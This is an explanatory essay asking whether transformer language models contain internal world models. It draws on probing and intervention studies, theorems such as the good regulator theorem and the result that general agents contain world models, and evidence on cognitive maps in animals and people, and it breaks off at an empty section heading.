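# Do transformers have the internal models that general intelligence is said to need?

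## What the claim says and how a transformer works

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which its developers tune on examples until the outputs are right. Researchers disagree about whether a transformer trained on text acquires something like an inner model of the world that the text describes, or a huge stock of memorised passages and rules of thumb. The disagreement matters for how capable such systems can become, because many people in the field think that general intelligence, the ability to handle almost any task including unfamiliar ones, requires an inner model. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* lists Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio, all prominent AI scientists, among those who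 consider such models essential. The view has never been unanimous, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had abandoned it by the late 1980s.

### The claim in four parts

Suppose Ana moves to a city she has never visited. In her first days she learns to recognise the station, the cathedral and the river, and to tell which of them she is near. She is forming internal representations, which are patterns of activity inside a system that stand for something and guide what the system does. Her representation of the cathedral is good if it lets her recognise the building from any side and in fog, and if it doesn't depend on temporary scaffolding.

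After some weeks, Ana has learned how the landmarks are laid out. She can point towards the station from her kitchen, though she has never walked there in a straight line. She now has a representational space, a set of possible representations whose distances and directions carry meaning, as they do on a map. The claim is about the ability to build such a space where none existed. Ana arrived with no mental map of the city and built one, and she can do the same for the metro, where distance means the number of stops, or for the seniority of her new colleagues. A person who could only add shops to a map she was born with would lack this ability, however well she recognised the shops.

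Then the nearest bridge closes for repairs. Before leaving home, Ana imagines walking to the next one, sees that it would leave her on the wrong side of the railway, and picks another route. She is making a prediction within the space. Finally, she connects the map with everything else she knows. The market blocks the river road on Saturdays and a friend lives on that road, so a Saturday visit means going on foot. If the friend moves, Ana revises the travel time, the bus line and the best place to meet without being told about each one. Her knowledge is organised in the sense that she can reach a fact from several directions, combine it with others and revise it consistently.

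People often have some of these abilities without the rest. A commuter who has taken the same bus for years may know every landmark on the route but not know where they are relative to one another. A visitor who has memorised the map may still not foresee that her detour ends at a locked gate.

Few authors set out all four parts together. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist at MIT, comes closest in *Language Is Not All You Need*. He holds that intelligence starts with the capacity "to model a changing world", to infer its present state and the likely effects of one's actions, and to choose actions accordingly. He thinks mice have this capacity and that humans also construct new models, with language helping them to recombine pieces of old ones from memory. He also thinks brains have the basic machinery from the start, so he doubts that learning patterns from ever more data is the best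 route to human-like intelligence.

Other works focus on one part of the claim. The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* emphasizes constructing new, higher-level models, without which a system is brittle in novel situations. *Predictive representations* (2024) treats certain predictive representations as possible building blocks of intelligence because adaptive behaviour often requires predicting future events. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, gives what may be the clearest practical argument. An agent that learns only which actions earn reward has to learn again when the task changes, whereas one that has learned how its surroundings respond to actions can reuse that knowledge for a new goal, as Ana can use the map that gets her to work to reach a pharmacy.

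### Craik's model in the head, and what "world model" now means

The idea is older than the field of AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and try out alternatives on it before acting. He called the power to predict events one of the most fundamental properties of thought. His example was an engineer who designs a bridge with a sufficient margin of safety instead of building one haphazardly and waiting to see whether it collapses. By a model he meant a physical system whose relations resemble those of the process it imitates. So Ana's brain needs states that are related to one another somewhat as the cathedral, the station and the river are, but nothing in it has to be shaped like a cathedral.

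Since then, the phrase "world model" has come to mean several different things. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, collects definitions in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Under one, a world model is simply a set of internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world. Under a stricter one, the representations must preserve as much of the environment's causal structure as the agent's tasks require. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, a world model is a component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Companies use the term even more loosely. World Labs, a company in the field, says in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) that the name covers both video generators that draw beautiful but physically impossible flames and physics engines that simulate combustion faithfully.

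Much of the confusion comes from running together two kinds of knowledge. A state representation is an internal record of how things are now: where Ana is, which way she faces, which bridges are open. A transition model is knowledge of how things change. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the standard notation, which for a single environment comes to

p(s′ | s, a)

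the probability of each possible next state s′, given the present state s and an action a. If Ana faces north and turns left, she will almost certainly face west. The state itself may be hidden. An agent usually gets only observations, such as the street in front of it, and has to infer the rest.

A world model in the full sense combines a state representation with a transition model, but many experiments test only for the state representation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) state in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that their definition of a world model does not require the ability to simulate the results of actions. A network that meets this definition may therefore be unable to plan a detour.

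Mitchell also describes a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, which ranks models by the questions they can answer. The lowest level is a look-up table, a list of stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows their relative positions tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Mitchell adds that each of these tools needs a user, and that nobody understands well what acts as the user of a model inside a brain or a machine.

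### How a transformer works

A transformer might receive the text "Ana left the station heading north. At the cathedral she turned right. She is now walking" and have to supply the next word.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that may run to thousands of entries. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector. The network consists of a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer adds something to the running vectors and leaves the sum for the next layer:

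new vector = old vector + contribution from attention + contribution from the feed-forward part

Attention moves information between positions. The layer computes three vectors from each running vector: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including the current one, which gives a score for each position, and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. The weighted average of the values determines what attention adds to the running vector at the current position. In the example, large weights on "north" and "right" would carry information from both words to the end of the text, where the answer is needed. A layer does this many times in parallel, with different queries and keys. The feed-forward part is a small network that works on each position separately, and it might turn "north" and "right" into "east".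 After the last layer, the program converts the final running vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The transformer design doesn't include a map, a compass or a list of facts. Some reinforcement-learning systems have a separate module for the world model, so their designers know where it is. In a transformer, anything of this kind has to arise during training, either in the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, or in the activations, the temporary values the network computes as it reads a particular text.

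Training begins with next-token prediction. Developers feed the model enormous quantities of text, and after each token the training procedure computes the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "east", a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss formula contains nothing about cities, but a model that kept track of Ana's heading would predict such sentences better.

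According to Zhu, current language models usually go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after they are trained to predict the next token. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers and a person or program scores them, for instance by checking a sum or running code. The training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained this way no longer purely imitates text.

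Two abilities of trained transformers complicate the search for internal models. In-context learning is adaptation to material in the prompt without any change to the weights. For example, a user can describe an invented city and ask for directions in it. Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the transformer writes out before its answer. Each written token becomes input for the next step, so the transformer can do more computation than one pass through its layers allows, and it can record intermediate results in the text. If it writes "she is facing east now" halfway through a long route, a correct final answer may depend more on that note than on any heading represented in its internal vectors.

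### Probes and interventions

Researchers train probes to find out what the activations contain. A probe is a small classifier or regression that takes a network's activations as input and is trained to predict some property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a translation network that receives sentences in English or French. A researcher records the activations of its first hidden layer and trains a probe to guess the language from those numbers alone, correcting it after each guess. If the error settles at a low value, the layer carries information about the language.

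A probe's success does not by itself show that the network computed the information. A powerful probe can compute the answer itself, so researchers usually keep probes small and linear. Even then, the information may already have been easy to extract from the input. Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography, so finding geography inside a network does not show that the network did anything interesting to get it. They call a world model "learned" only if a function as simple as the probe could not have recovered it from the raw input.

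A probe can also detect a related property instead of the intended one. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA, a language model from Meta, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were 72 to 97 per cent accurate, but on negated versions of the same statements their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably detected something that was only correlated with truth.

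In an intervention, a researcher tests what the activations do by editing them during a run and watching the output. Li and colleagues use a 2017 example in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network (of an older type than the transformer) to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

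A positive result like this is strong evidence of causation. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in more than one place or write it again at a later layer. A network can also store more features than its vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so an edit aimed at one may disturb others.

### Three grades of evidence

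Information is decodable if an outside observer can read it out of a model's activations, whether or not the model does anything with it. Li and colleagues state the requirement exactly. Let w be the real situation, φ(w) the simplified description that the researcher cares about (Ana's heading, say) and z the activations that the network computes from a text about w. The network contains a model of the heading if some simple function g gives

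g(z) = φ(w)

at least to a good approximation. That can hold even if every later layer ignores the part of z that g reads.

A model causally uses a representation if changing the representation changes the output in a way that fits what it represents. Editing Ana's heading from "east" to "west" should make the model finish Ana's sentence with "west" and change which landmark it places ahead of her. If the edit only produces gibberish, it shows that the activations affected the output, but not that the model used them as a heading.

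The most demanding grade is flexible deployability, where the system can use the representation for tasks other than the one that produced it. Ana built her map by walking to work, but she can also use it to tell a stranger which of two cafés is nearer the river. A network would not meet this standard if it had a causally effective record of Ana's heading that could help it complete route descriptions but not draw a sketch map.

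Li and colleagues' criteria don't go this far. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) comes closer by testing how a trained model adapts to new tasks. The experimenter proposes a set of states and devises tasks whose answers depend only on the state. If the model has organised its inputs by state, then after a few examples it should treat any two histories that end in the same state alike. For example, two walks that leave Ana on the same corner, facing the same way, should get the same answers however different the walks were.

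### What philosophers add

Philosophers of cognitive science use two conditions to decide whether an inner structure counts as a map. Relations among the internal states must correspond to relations among the things they stand for, and the system must use that correspondence in doing what it does. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses the term "exploitable structural correspondence" and discusses unexploited correspondences separately. The second condition rules out most candidates, because correspondences are easy to find. With enough internal states to choose from, someone could pair them with the streets of almost any city.

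Yetman applies a related test, with more parts, to language models. A state R represents a feature if R carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour concerning the feature, and R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether all four are necessary. He illustrates them with a paper map of Toronto. Someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk is not using it as a map. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing its owner does in relation to ink depends on the map.

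Probes provide evidence about Yetman's information condition and interventions about his causal condition, so his test matches the two lower grades fairly well. A structure could meet all four of his conditions, however, without the system being able to use it for new purposes.

Yetman is also wary of inferring a map from success alone. He imagines Maha, who is driving home by a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she gets there. She may have used a map in her head, or she may have tried every road in turn or followed a rule, such as taking every second right, that happens to work in that town. Failure would not prove that she had no map either, since roadworks might have blocked every route. One trip cannot show whether she has a map, but the rule would become a less plausible explanation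 if she kept arriving from new starting points with different streets closed each time.

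## Mathematical arguments that capable agents must model their world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on inner models by the late 1980s, and he explained why in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation*. He argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a wall whenever it needs to gains little from a stored description of the wall, which may be out of date. Brooks thought that all intelligent behaviour could arise in agents that keep sensing and acting, without learning explicit representations of their surroundings. Ana could cross her new city this way, by reading street signs and turning back at closed bridges.

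Brooks was attacking a particular kind of model. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review with the same title as his paper, quotes a later text in which he says traditional AI expected an objective model of the world, made of separate entities that the system tracks over time and that correspond one to one with things outside. In that text, he also says critics often took him to advocate no representation at all.

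An engineer can support Brooks by building a robot that does its job without a model, though each robot shows this for only one job. His opponents have a harder task, because to show that capable agents need a model they must have a proof that rules out every possible design, including those nobody has thought of.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is older than Brooks's paper. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that anyone who controls a complicated system has to model it. Their regulator is anything that responds to disturbances so as to keep outcomes in check, such as an airport control tower, or a hunter's brain as a pheasant flies past at an unpredictable angle. The system is in some state s, the regulator responds with r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Regulation succeeds, by their definition,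 when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

The proof first shows that an optimal regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes from the same state. Suppose a heating system responds to frost sometimes with full power, which makes the room warm, and sometimes with half power, which leaves it cool. If the room is warm 80 per cent of the time overall, the entropy of the outcomes is 0.72 bits. If the system used full power more often in frost, and the share of warm rooms rose to 90 per cent, the entropy would fall to 0.47 bits, so the original mix was not optimal. When several responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator can keep one and drop the others without changing the outcome. This leaves a rule that assigns exactly one response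 to each state. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system and conclude that a brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

Most people would not call such a rule a model, because it assigns responses to states and need not contain any prediction. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule can even be constant. For example, if bolting a door always keeps it shut, a doorkeeper who always bolts it is an optimal regulator and, by this definition, a model of the people outside. The measure of success is also odd, because low entropy only means that outcomes are predictable. A control tower that made every aircraft crash would score perfectly. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but say these are all unnecessarily complex.

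John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggests in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the original Good Regulator paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. He objects that a model usually reconstructs the values of the system's variables, which an optimal regulator need not do. He also proposes a version of the theorem in which an information bottleneck forces the regulator to build a model. Suppose Ana must condense everything she has seen of the city into one small page of notes before she learns where she will have to go. Directions to the pharmacy would be useless if she had to go to the harbour, so she would do best to draw a map. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the theorem to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

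Artificial life researchers, including Valentino Braitenberg and Randall Beer, have described many simple agents that apparently do their tasks with no internal model. The slogan could still hold for these agents if any set of beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to them counts as a model. But those beliefs might be trivial, and an engineer would then learn very little from the slogan.

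### Agents that cope with changed surroundings

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved, as Richens and colleagues summarise it, that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal world model, which includes knowledge of what influences what.

Suppose that the flag on the cathedral comes down and the park gate closes within the same minute every evening. Ana can plan her evenings knowing only that the two happen together. But if the flagpole breaks, she can predict what the gate will do only if she knows which event causes the other. The gate may stay open if the gatekeeper waits for the flag to come down, but it will close as usual if the verger lowers the flag on seeing the gate close.

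Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns agents that pursue new goals in a familiar environment. The researchers conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge.

### Reading an environment off an agent's choices

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state the environment is in. The agent has at least two actions to choose from and can get from any state to any other. The probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. For instance, if Ana boards the next tram at the station, it takes her to the market with probability p and otherwise to the harbour.

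A simple goal is to reach some state or perform some action now, at the next step or eventually. An agent can also receive n simple goals to achieve in order, and Richens and colleagues call n the depth. A composite goal joins such sequences with "or". For example, their maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent is a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on the goal and the history so far.

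They don't require it to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ (delta) if, for every composite goal of depth up to n,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance

With δ = 0.5, if the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 40 per cent. This is the only requirement on the agent, which may be a brain, a transformer or a hand-written program, and may have been trained in any way.

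To recover p, an experimenter gives Ana an either-or goal. She must turn left or right, then take the tram from the station N times. If she turns left, she must end up at the market at most k times, and if she turns right, more than k times. When k is small she should turn right, and when k is close to N she should turn left. A perfect agent switches at the median number of market trips, which is about pN. If p is 0.3 and N is 100, she switches when k is about 30. Someone who sees only her first turns can therefore estimate p by dividing the switching point by N. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition model.

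An imperfect agent blurs the switching point. With δ = 0.5, Ana may choose the less likely option provided it is at least half as likely as the other. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the option she chooses has a probability of at least one third, or (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) in general. That keeps the switching point out of the tails of the distribution. A standard result, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, then puts it within √(1/(1 − δ)) standard deviations of the mean, where one standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing by N gives the error in the estimate:

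√( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

Each tram ride uses two simple goals (board at the station, then arrive at the right kind of place) and the first turn adds one more, so N rides make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Putting (n − 1)/2 in place of N gives the bound in Theorem 1, where p̂ is the estimate:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the fraction at depth 51 (25 rides) is 0.5/25 and the error is at most about 0.14. At depth 201 (100 rides), the fraction is 0.5/100 and the error is at most about 0.07. The bound is loose. A direct calculation from the binomial distribution for 100 rides shows that the switching point must lie between 48 and 52, so the estimate is within 0.02 of the true value.

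For any δ below 1, the bound on the error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows. So an agent that usually fails at very long tasks may still have to encode accurate probabilities, as long as its success rate stays above a fixed fraction of the best possible rate. Rare events are an exception. If one tram in a hundred goes to the market, the bound at depth 201 with δ = 0.5 is about 0.014, which is larger than the true probability of 0.01, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

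Older theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it had beliefs about the world, but those beliefs can be false. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is useless at depth 1, and Theorem 2 shows that no other method would help if an agent pursues only goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. Suppose Ana wants to be at the market after her next move, and two trams each go there with probability p. Either choice is optimal whatever p is, so we can't infer p from her choice. Even if one tram is more likely to go there, she only needs to know which one, not the exact probabilities.

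Many of the behaviours Brooks had in mind are roughly of this kind. A robot that swerves whenever its sensors detect an obstacle may never need to predict where it will end up. Together, the two theorems imply that the need for a transition model arises in long sequences of dependent steps, where planning also becomes useful.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though agents at every level of experience failed completely at some goals, which meant that Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them.

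The experiment offers only limited support, because the researchers had built these agents to learn a transition model and plan with it. It shows that researchers can use well-chosen questions to recover a model that an agent already has, even when the agent is far from reliable. It doesn't show that an agent designed without a model would acquire one, so that claim depends on the theorem alone.

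### Adding chance and hidden states

The 2025 proof allows trams to be unpredictable, but it requires the agent to see the true state and always make the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

An agent that randomises reveals less. The experimenter now has to look for the value of k at which Ana stops favouring one turn over the other, and δ must be below one half. The reason is easy to see. If Ana simply tosses a coin between left and right, her chance of success is one half whatever k is. That is always at least half of the best achievable chance, so she meets the standard for δ = 0.5 while knowing nothing about trams. For smaller δ, with N rides, the error is at most

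√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and 100 rides this comes to about 0.087, compared with 0.056 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

The extension to hidden states holds even when the agent can't tell one state from another. Suppose that Ana wears a blindfold and every place in the city feels the same to her. If her failure rate is low, she must still encode the probability that the tram goes to the market. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals have no deadline, so Ana can wander at random and will eventually take the tram as often as she needs to. She uses her knowledge only to choose her first turn, and she may even achieve her goal without finding out that she has. The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If they concerned only what Ana can observe, a blindfolded agent could be optimal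 without knowing anything about the city. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

He also shows that simpler goals are enough. One of the original either-or goals can cover an enormous number of different sequences, since the market trips may come in any order. He needs only two sequences at a time, such as "one tram goes to the market" and "the next three do not", and compares p with (1 − p)³. If a perfect agent prefers three misses to one hit, but one hit to four misses, then p must lie between about 0.28 and 0.32. The agent has to master far fewer goals, so it is harder to dismiss the theorem as applying only to impossibly general agents.

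### How far the proofs reach

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, meaning that an agent cannot become competent at long-range tasks without learning how its environment works. That seems right if their assumptions hold. But their proof shows only that the transition model can be recovered from the policy, and they acknowledge that it does not show whether or how the agent uses that model.

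A printed table could list the correct first turn for every either-or goal. A reader could work out p from the point in the tram column where the answer switches, even though no entry contains p and the table doesn't predict or plan. Such a table would be extremely large, so an agent with limited memory would probably do better to store p once and calculate the answers. This efficiency argument is plausible and similar to Wentworth's bottleneck, but it isn't part of the theorem.

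A policy is a function of the network's activations, so Richens and colleagues infer that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model. A probe could still fail to find that model, because no single pattern of activity has to encode p. Each question yields only a choice between left and right, and p appears only when someone compares the choices across many goals.

Richens and colleagues also suggest that training on a few simple tasks could give an agent enough knowledge to generalise, in principle, to any task. An outsider who extracts the agent's transition model can use it with a planning program to get good plans for any goal. But the agent itself may have no such program, in which case it cannot use its knowledge for goals beyond those it has mastered.

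So Brooks is partly right. The theorem is compatible with his view if he meant only that agents need no explicit, separate description of the world to consult. But it contradicts him, at least for the kind of environments it covers, if he meant that an agent could become good at long and varied tasks without knowing how its environment behaves.

The theorem bears on only one of the four abilities that general intelligence may need, which is prediction. It takes the states as given and defines every goal in terms of them, so it assumes the division of the city into stations and markets that Ana had to learn for herself. It also doesn't require a new representational space. The recovered model is a list of probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state, or 2,000 numbers in the 20-state experiment. The list doesn't record that the market is nearer to the cathedral than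 to the harbour; someone would have to work that out from the probabilities. The theorem doesn't require organised knowledge either. If a closed bridge changes a hundred entries at once, the theorem no longer describes the environment, so an agent could revise each entry separately, after a hundred failures, without contradicting the theorem. The 2024 result on changing environments comes closer to requiring organised knowledge, though causal knowledge is only part of what consistent revision needs.

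### When a language model meets the conditions

A language model that only continues text has not been given a goal in the theorem's sense. An agent built from one, which receives instructions and then edits files or books tickets, is a better candidate, but its environment still doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions well. Some states can't be reached from others, since the agent cannot unsend an email, and the environment changes when people update software while the agent is using it. The agent also sees only part of its environment. Cifuentes's extension helps with this, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the stricter requirement on δ would apply.

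The competence condition is harder to check. An agent must come within a fixed fraction of the best achievable performance on every goal in the relevant set, including goals that involve counting a hundred tram rides. A benchmark score is an average over selected tasks, so an agent can score well while failing some of them completely. The 20-state experiment suggests that a good average may be enough in practice, but its agents were small and had a transition model by design.

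The proof uses only the agent's first action, so the agent must already know the probabilities when it receives the goal. A language model that explores an unfamiliar computer system and gradually works out how it behaves would fail these tests at the start, even if it ended with an excellent model of the system. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to in-context learning, which may account for much of a language model's flexibility.

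The method needs only the agent's choices, so an experimenter could apply it to an AI system whose weights are private. If the agent's choices fit its own beliefs closely enough, the same questions recover those beliefs, whether or not they are true. However, the recovered world model would belong to the whole system that produced the choices, including its chain of thought, saved notes and any program it consulted. An agent that chose correctly by looking at a tram timetable would pass as easily as one that had memorized it, so finding out whether the transformer itself contains the world model requires looking inside it.

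## What human and animal minds suggest

Richens and colleagues' theorem is only about prediction. The case for the other three abilities comes mainly from psychology and neuroscience. People have all four abilities to some degree, and experimenters have spent about a century working out which of them other animals share.

### Maps in the brain

In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Edward Tolman reviewed two decades of maze experiments. In one, he and Charles Honzik ran rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions. One group found food at the end every time and another never did. A third group found nothing for ten days and made many wrong turns, but the day after it first found food, it made about as few errors as the group that had always found it. These rats had learned the maze without any reward and used what they knew once they expected food. The result counted against the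 view, held by many psychologists at the time, that rats learned a maze because food at the end strengthened the turns that had led to it.

That comes close to flexible deployability, because the learning came before the goal. It doesn't require a map, though, since a rat could have done the same by remembering separately what lay beyond each turn. Another experiment in the review tests spatial knowledge more directly. After rats learned a roundabout route to food, the experimenters blocked it and offered 18 new paths fanning out from the start. The most popular path, taken by 36 per cent of the rats, led almost straight to where the food had been, but a lamp near the food may have guided them. There is also some dispute about what Tolman meant by a map. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman's article as an early explanation in terms of representations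 badly distorts it.

Recordings from single neurons later gave much better evidence. A place cell fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, while a grid cell fires in many, according to *The GridCAT*, a paper on software for analysing brain scans. Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves (2020) write in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* that a grid cell's firing locations form a hexagonal lattice, and that neighbouring cells share its spacing and orientation. Such a lattice could let the brain measure distance and direction.

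Place cells seem to play a part in prediction too. Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward*, recorded them in rats that had paused at a junction in a maze. Cells for the places ahead fired in order, first along one arm and then along the other. Researchers can also intervene on place cells, much as they do on neural networks. Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells*, trained mice to lick for a reward at one point in a virtual corridor. When the researchers used light to activate the place cells for that point, the mice licked as though they had reached it.

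### A map of birds

*Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code* (Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens, 2016) tested whether brains use maps for anything besides places. It used cartoon birds that differed only in the length of their necks and legs, so each bird can be treated as a point on a plane, and a gradual change in its shape as movement across that plane. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *How the Brain Makes Sense with Mental Maps* (2016) reports that 28 people trained for several hours on a computer game in which they reshaped the birds and learned which shapes went with which symbols. In a brain scanner, each person then watched a bird change for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more, and chose the symbol that matched the shape the bird would have reached.

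A scanner can't pick out individual grid cells, so the researchers looked for an indirect sign. If many cells share one lattice, their combined activity should depend on the direction of movement, with six peaks in a full circle:

signal = b + A cos(6(θ − φ))

Here θ is the direction in which the bird is changing, φ is the orientation of that person's lattice, b is a baseline and A is the size of the effect. The signal is highest when θ differs from φ by a multiple of 60 degrees, and lowest halfway between these peaks. To avoid finding a pattern in noise, researchers estimate φ from one part of the data and look for the peaks in another.

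Constantinescu and colleagues found the six peaks in much the same brain regions that are active when people move through physical space. The pattern was consistent between sessions more than a week apart. The volunteers weren't consciously aware that the birds formed a continuous space, so they were probably not just picturing a chart. Their brains had apparently mapped an unfamiliar set of shapes within a few hours. Behrens, Muller and colleagues, in *What Is a Cognitive Map?*, accordingly use Tolman's term for the organisation of knowledge in general.

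Later results are mixed. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* (2024) reports a similar signal for a social space, and Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, found one for emotions, whether faces or phrases conveyed them. But Kaya and colleagues found no sixfold symmetry when 22 Italian speakers listened to sounds gliding between vowels, which also lie roughly on a plane. The responses seemed to reflect the sounds' phonetic features instead. Their study used electrodes on the scalp and sounds lasting a quarter of a second, so it is not a direct replication. *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people* (2024) found no sixfold symmetry in people blind from early life. Even in the sighted volunteers, it appeared only when the researchers analysed the two halves of the brain separately.

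It is also unclear how much people rely on the signal. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* (2025), volunteers transferred what they had learned to a rotated version of a task before the grid-like code had rotated to match. Ma and Kragel found that the grid-like signal for emotions did not depend on what people did, whereas a signal for distance in the same region predicted their judgements. By the standards researchers apply to transformers, the map of birds is decodable, but nobody has shown that people use it as mice use their place cells.

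### How children come to understand number

A plane whose axes are neck length and leg length is only modestly new, because people can already see both lengths. In *The Origin of Concepts*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2009) makes the bolder claim that children build representations that can express things their earlier ones could not.

Her main example is number. Infants start with two systems, neither of which can represent exactly seven. The first tracks up to three objects. One-year-olds who watch crackers going into two boxes will crawl to the box with three rather than the box with two, but they choose at random between two and four. The second is approximate and lets six-month-olds tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12.

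Many two-year-olds can recite the number words up to ten. If an experimenter asks for one toy, they hand over one, but if she asks for any other number, they grab a handful. Some months later they learn what "two" means, and later "three". Then, usually between the ages of three and four, they work out how to give any number they can count to. Carey thinks the child has noticed that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object. On this account, children form a new concept using a list they first memorized without knowing what it meant.

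The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this kind of learning is impossible. He thought that learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis about it, and that a learner can form only hypotheses that her existing concepts can express. On this view, the child must be combining concepts she already has. *Does Learning to Count Involve a Semantic Induction?* (Davidson, Eng and Barner, 2012) reports that many children who could count out the right number of toys still didn't know whether adding one object to a box of, say, five made six or seven. This suggests that the general insight comes later than Carey supposed, and probably more gradually. Children clearly gain an ability they lacked, but the experiments don't show whether they do so by creating new concepts or by combining old ones.

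In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), Annette Karmiloff-Smith examined what happens after a child can already do a task. In one experiment, children balanced blocks on a narrow support, and some of the blocks had a hidden weight at one end. Four- and five-year-olds succeeded by feel. Six- and seven-year-olds did worse because they placed every block at its midpoint and declared the weighted ones impossible to balance. Eight- and nine-year-olds could balance both kinds. Karmiloff-Smith argued that the youngest children could use their knowledge only within a routine, and that the older children had turned it into an explicit theory. The theory was wrong at first, but they could apply it to new blocks, talk about it and correct it. She called this process, which turns inert knowledge into knowledge that can be used flexibly, representational redescription. It suggests that success at a task may come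 well before the knowledge behind it is of any wider use.

### Concepts as regions

Nautilus' *New Evidence for the Geometry of Thought* connects the bird study with the work of the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) that concepts are regions of a space. Its dimensions are qualities such as hue, weight or pitch, and the nearer two things are in the space, the more alike they seem. He adds that natural concepts are convex. A region C is convex if, for any two points x and y in it and any t between 0 and 1,

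t x + (1 − t) y is also in C

so everything between two members is a member as well. If two shades both count as red, so does every shade between them.

The proposal may explain why people need so few examples. Suppose a child averages the few dogs and cats she has seen into one typical dog and one typical cat, then gives each new animal the name of whichever is nearer. With ordinary straight-line distance, this rule always divides the space into convex regions, so a few examples are enough to set the whole boundary. But the child needs the right dimensions first, because stretching or bending the space can make a convex region concave. A theory of regions doesn't explain where a dimension like exact number comes from, so something like Carey's account is still needed.

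### What experts know

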